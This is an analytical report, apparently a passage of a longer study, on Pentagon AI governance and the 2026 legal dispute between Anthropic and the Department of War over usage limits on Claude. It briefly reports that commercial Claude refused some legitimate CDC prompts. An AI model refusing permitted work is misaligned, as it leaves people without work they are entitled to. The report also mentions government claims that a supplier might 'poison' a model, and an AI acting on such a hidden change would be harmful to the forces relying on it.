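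Supporters of Responsible AI reply that the choice is partly false. The Pathway argued that testing would speed up adoption because troops hesitate to use tools they don't trust. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) that responsible AI should be considered the same as AI that works in operations. This argument is plausible for a gearbox predictor that keeps raising false alarms, but it fails when users like and believe a tool that gives wrong answers. It's also a convenient argument for people who want more testing.

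The strategy kept the name "Responsible AI" but gave it a new meaning. According to GAO, the strategy clarified that Responsible AI is to use models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. In 2020, the term described limits and duties that the department accepted for itself, but under the strategy it also means freedom from limits that suppliers set. Counting how often the phrase appears in Pentagon documents would not reveal this change.

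Strategies are easy to replace. GAO considered a recommendation fulfilled because the department had included principles for accountable AI in its 2023 strategy, but Hegseth issued his own strategy little more than two years later.

Presidential policy changed just as quickly. President Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI in national security came with a framework that prohibited certain uses, such as removing human control from decisions to use nuclear weapons. For other "high-impact" uses, it required agencies to assess the risks, test and monitor the systems, and keep an inventory. Because these rules were in presidential documents, Trump could remove their basis less than 20 months later with NSPM-11, without asking Congress.

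Trump kept some safeguards, though. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on NSPM-11 promises that AI systems in the field will be robust, steerable and controllable. "Controllable" is close to "governable", one of the Pentagon's 2020 principles. Two presidents who agreed on little else about AI have now also supported testing.

In a letter of 21 September, three Democratic senators, Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons, complained that agencies had put rapid adoption and "experimentation" ahead of effective governance.

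### Old duties under new names

Three weeks before the senators wrote, the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, approved the Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), which took effect on 8 September. The instruction is meant to speed up software development, and it encourages programmers to use AI. But as described in Harper's *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (2026), it also contains most of the 2020 principles in a more practical form.

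| 2020 principle | Nearest duty in the software instruction |
|---|---|
| Responsible | Developers remain fully accountable for code that AI writes or changes |
| Equitable | Digital tools should detect unintended bias so that staff can deal with it |
| Traceable | Teams record the models, versions and main datasets they used |
| Reliable | Services and agencies check performance before deployment and monitor it afterwards |
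| Governable | A person must approve AI-made changes to safety-critical or security-critical functions |

The last match is only partial, because approving a code change beforehand is different from being able to switch off a system that misbehaves. Still, three of GAO's ten officials did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems after fielding, and the instruction now requires it. The duty to monitor is more binding under Hegseth than it was under Hicks.

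Similar duties appear in other specialised rules. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) is a manual for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Other department guidance covers the cyber risks of an AI system from purchase to disposal. According to ExecutiveGov, public affairs staff also have an instruction on AI, with its own five principles.

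Many of the technical duties are moving to other offices, which could help those duties last. Testers, cybersecurity specialists and software engineers belong to professions with their own training and jobs, and responsible AI staff have hardly had time to develop such a profession. A programmer may also find a rule about approving code easier to follow than a tenet about trust. SUBSAFE has benefited from similarly exact rules.

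Other parts of the work have no obvious new office. A software instruction can't make the services share what they learn, put safety into the requirements for a targeting system, or get allies to accept common norms. Dividing the work among several offices also makes it more likely that no office will deal with a problem. At a hearing in May 2025, Representative Don Bacon, a Republican, said that the department had plenty of principles but was often unclear about who was responsible for what.

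The new rules need staff as much as the old ones did. The weapons-testing office wrote the manual for testing AI systems in December 2024, six months before Hegseth cut most of its civilian posts. The software instruction relies on people to review AI-written code for security flaws, logical errors and subtle bugs. If AI triples a team's output and the number of reviewers stays the same, they can give each line only a third of the attention. The Department of War's guide for its programmers, *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance*, warns that software teams are already deploying AI tools "at a rate that outpaces governance".

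## Contract terms that limit how the military uses AI

Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 redefined Responsible AI as freedom from suppliers' usage policies. His department was already arguing about such a policy with Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. Anthropic's contract terms prohibited the armed forces from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans. By March the Department of Defense had declared Anthropic a risk to national security, and in November the two sides were still in court.

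### Where a limit can sit in a contract

A contract can restrict the use of an AI system in several places, and the power to change the restriction depends on the place.

| Term | Example | Who can change it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's usage policy | No use in lethal autonomous warfare | The supplier for new customers, normally both sides once they have signed | Before signing, or by amendment |
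| Buyer's required clause | The department may make "any lawful use" of the model | The secretary or the White House, though a supplier can refuse to sign | At once for new contracts, by amendment for old ones |
| Test and disclosure duties | The supplier reveals what filters it has added | The buyer when it asks for bids, both sides afterwards | Before signing, or by amendment |
| Option to renew | Another year on terms already agreed | The government alone decides whether to use it | At the end of each period |
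| Termination | The department no longer wants the product, or the supplier has broken the terms | Mostly the government | Usually at any time |

The government has more bargaining power in most disputes. It can normally end a contract simply because its needs have changed, as long as it pays for the work already done. The supplier's main power is to refuse to sign.

The effect of contract limits also depends on how agencies buy the AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) separates AI bought as a product, such as software, from AI that a supplier provides as a continuing service. A supplier that hands over a product has little except the contract to hold the customer to its promises, but one that runs a service may be able to monitor how customers use it, or withdraw it. GAO also found agencies developing advanced AI through agreements outside the federal purchasing regulations,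 so a standard clause in those regulations does not automatically apply to every deal.

### Two limits on Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024, and the Department of Defense used a special government version from March 2025. The best account of the terms is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts. The military version of Anthropic's usage policy was looser than the public one. By January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

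Lin called this policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic cannot see what military users type into Claude, and it cannot alter a model or shut it down once the department has installed it. If an intelligence unit fed Claude the phone locations of a million Americans, the unit would be breaking the terms, but Anthropic would probably never find out.

A supplier can also train a model to refuse certain requests. Unlike a contract term, this limit works without the user's cooperation. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Government lawyers later cited the episode repeatedly, though it had nothing to do with weapons.

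The department accepted the limits for some time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025, six months into Trump's second term, it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

### From a negotiation to a blacklist

That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance.

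Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spent three months exchanging emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was not reliable enough to kill without human control, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen when they wrote existing laws. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

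Michael had a practical objection. He said Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but an official imagining a missile attack would have heard it as having to ask a company for permission to fire.

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth's strategy memorandum ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services. On 24 February he met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the language. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets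 the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires. Lin later observed that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security, while the second treated it as essential.

Amodei replied publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted.

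The next afternoon, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and others that relied on it six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and forbade military contractors to do any business with it, even business unrelated to defence.

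The official reasons came afterwards, in a four-page justification by Michael dated 2 March. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws and two answers

Hegseth had used two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

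| | Section 3252 of the defence code | Section 4713 of the procurement code |
|---|---|---|
| Who might pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | District court in San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
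| First ruling | 26 March: blocked the measures | 8 April: let the designation stand for the time being |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the department, by two votes to one |

In April the appeals judges considered the war with Iran important. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes them weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the department obtains AI during a conflict. A war makes it harder for a supplier to defend a safety limit in court, and it also makes waivers of safety rules easier to justify.

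Lin ruled in August that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a hearing beforehand. She also found that the company did not fit the legal definition of a supply chain risk. The department had first argued that Anthropic might switch Claude off or change it during an operation. When evidence showed that Anthropic had no such access, government lawyers argued that it might "poison" a future version. They conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. Lin did reject Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

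The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result in September, partly because the statute it applied is broader. Judge Gregory Katsas held that training a model to refuse tasks counts as "manipulating" it (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*). The judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). But they said the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

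Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She did not think the law covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). Her objection seems justified because, as the National Law Review points out, a software company could become a supply chain risk on the majority's reading because it can cut off customers who don't pay.

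The two courts also disagreed about free speech, which their different statutes can't explain. The appeals judges thought the contract dispute had caused the designation, since the department had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years. Lin answered that it had tolerated the usage limits for years too. Her argument is stronger when applied to the punishment, because officials wrote about the company's hostility "through the press" in the memorandum that justified it. But the department would probably have stopped buying Claude over the contract terms alone, and Lin agreed that it was free to do so.

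For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it. Lin's ruling stops the department from banning contractors' other dealings with Anthropic, and stops the agencies covered by her order from carrying out Trump's wider ban.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. Anthropic argued in its petition that the ruling had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that presumptively covers every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. In the latest filing reported, on 18 November, the government opposed the request and told the court that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) predicts in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive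 Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for that forecast, since full appeals courts turn down most such requests.

The department has not changed its position. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" a supply chain risk. He complained that its terms ruled out "battlefield management" and "weapons development". Those prohibitions are much wider than the two that Lin found Anthropic had insisted on keeping.

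### What other suppliers accepted

Hegseth told Amodei in February that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. Under his January order, any company that wants a new contract for AI services is supposed to accept "any lawful use", so those suppliers have little opportunity to start raising them.

OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. The deal apparently included a "safety layer", but Amodei called it "safety theater" in a leaked message to his staff. Amodei's description is weak evidence of what OpenAI gave up, because he was an angry competitor who had just lost a customer and Lin's order does not reproduce OpenAI's contract. If the safety layer is software that blocks certain requests, it could in principle restrain users more than Anthropic's unenforceable terms did. It would also be the kind of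 built-in restriction that the D.C. Circuit has since said can make a supplier a security risk.

In March, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity, and trade associations of technology companies also filed in support. The department already had its deal with OpenAI by then.

### The government's own terms

NSPM-11, Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security, set a general policy in response to the dispute. Suppliers must not be able to disable or alter AI systems that the forces depend on. The government must end its contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, and waivers can last at most a year.

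The first requirement is sensible, because a unit under fire should not depend on software that a company's managers can switch off. Anthropic's arrangement already came close to meeting it, since the company could not access models once they were installed. But if a supplier can't withdraw a model that turns out to have a dangerous fault, the department has to notice the fault and act itself. The department needs testers to do this, and it has been cutting their numbers.

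The effect of the second requirement depends on what officials count as acting against the policy. If repeatedly refusing a contract term counts, few companies will refuse more than once. Trump allows at most a year for an exception that keeps a disfavoured supplier, but Directive 3000.09, which he has ordered the department to update, sets no time limit on waivers of the safety reviews for autonomous weapons.

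The department has started to use contracts to control the output of AI models. On 20 October 2026 John Tenaglia, who oversees its contracting policy, sent buyers three templates for enforcing what the administration calls "Unbiased AI Principles". The Vanguard USA, citing DefenseScoop, describes them as a form for choosing what a supplier must disclose, standard wording for requests for bids, and standard wording for contracts. The principles come from Trump's 2025 order against "woke AI". They require language models to answer factual questions truthfully and to stay neutral instead of favouring "ideological dogmas".

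In a December 2025 memorandum, the White House budget office had already told agencies to put the principles into every new request for bids for a language model. Where practicable, agencies should also amend an existing contract before using an option to extend it. A supplier that refuses to correct a violation can lose the contract for default. The memorandum exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply the rules there too.

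The same contracting procedures could be used to apply different principles. A later administration could use the templates to require human supervision or accident reports, and could add those terms to old contracts as each option came due. Some of the current requirements might also help with safety. For example, companies that adapt another firm's model may have to disclose their filters, system prompts and fine-tuning. The Air Force respondent who told GAO that suppliers disclosed too little about their models might welcome that requirement.

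The department is much worse at spreading terms that no political leader is pushing. For its April 2026 report, GAO examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies, including the Department of Defense, and 44 related contracts and agreements. None of the agencies systematically collected lessons from its purchases, because no policy required it. A contracting officer who finds a good way to secure data rights or test a model may therefore have no means of passing it on. The sample is small, but officials confirmed the finding, and all four agencies accepted GAO's recommendation to collect lessons systematically.

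### Who should set the limits

One argument for leaving the limits to government is that voters can remove a president but have no say over a company's chief executive. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, filed the only brief on the government's side in the D.C. Circuit. It accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. Its fellow Joel Thayer objects to a company that becomes embedded in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". People who like Anthropic's two limits might object to a supplier that refused to let its software help defend a particular ally. A force that uses a dozen suppliers could also end up with a dozen sets of rules, more than any soldier could be expected to remember.

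Supporters of suppliers' limits can answer that "lawful" is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. American law does not ban autonomous weapons, and the main rule on them is a directive that the department can rewrite. A company that agrees to any lawful use therefore also agrees to whatever the executive later permits. The supplier may also know things that the buyer doesn't. Amodei told Michael that his proposals came from understanding "how these particular models behave". A warning that a model can't reliably choose whom to kill is similar to a truck maker's statement of a maximum load, which isn't a claim to a veto over the army's logistics. The comparison works less well for surveillance, where Anthropic's objection was as much about rights as about reliability.

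Whether a company's refusal amounts to a veto depends on how many other suppliers the military has. Anthropic was the first company to put one of the most advanced models on the department's classified networks. According to a CNBC report cited by Freedom Bunker, the military kept using Claude in the Iran war after talks collapsed. During those months the department depended on a company it distrusted, which gave it a legitimate reason to look for other suppliers. But other suppliers were available, and Amodei had offered to help it switch.

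Elected governments have a better claim than companies to decide what soldiers may do. That claim is strongest when Congress decides in public, as it would for autonomous weapons under the Senate's draft defence bill, and weaker when a secretary decides through a contract clause. But it doesn't oblige a company to sell. The government can set its own limits and buy elsewhere without calling a supplier a saboteur for declining.

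### How long a contract limit lasts

Anthropic's limits on military use of Claude applied under Joe Biden and stayed in place under Donald Trump, whose officials bought more access to Claude with the limits attached. The limits lasted about two years, until the defence department's leaders decided they wanted different terms.

A contract limit has one advantage over most safety rules because a company has a stake in defending it. When the department emptied its civilian-harm programme, no one the programme had protected could sue to restore it. Anthropic had lawyers, a public platform and a commercial reason to fight. It could also afford to lose the customer. The company told Lin that the full measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026, yet investors valued it at almost $2 trillion when its shares began trading. A small firm that depended on defence contracts would probably have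 signed by the deadline.

But even a complete victory in court would not bring the limits back. The lawsuits are about whether the government may blacklist Anthropic, and Lin said in March that the department did not have to use its products. When the buyer changes supplier, the old supplier's policy no longer applies. The limits would have ended eventually anyway, as the $200 million agreement was due to run out in 2027 and the department could have asked for new terms then.

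The two limits would last longer if the department wrote them into its own standard clauses, because they would then apply no matter which company won the contract. A future secretary could add them by memorandum, as Hegseth did with "any lawful use", and a successor could remove them the same way.
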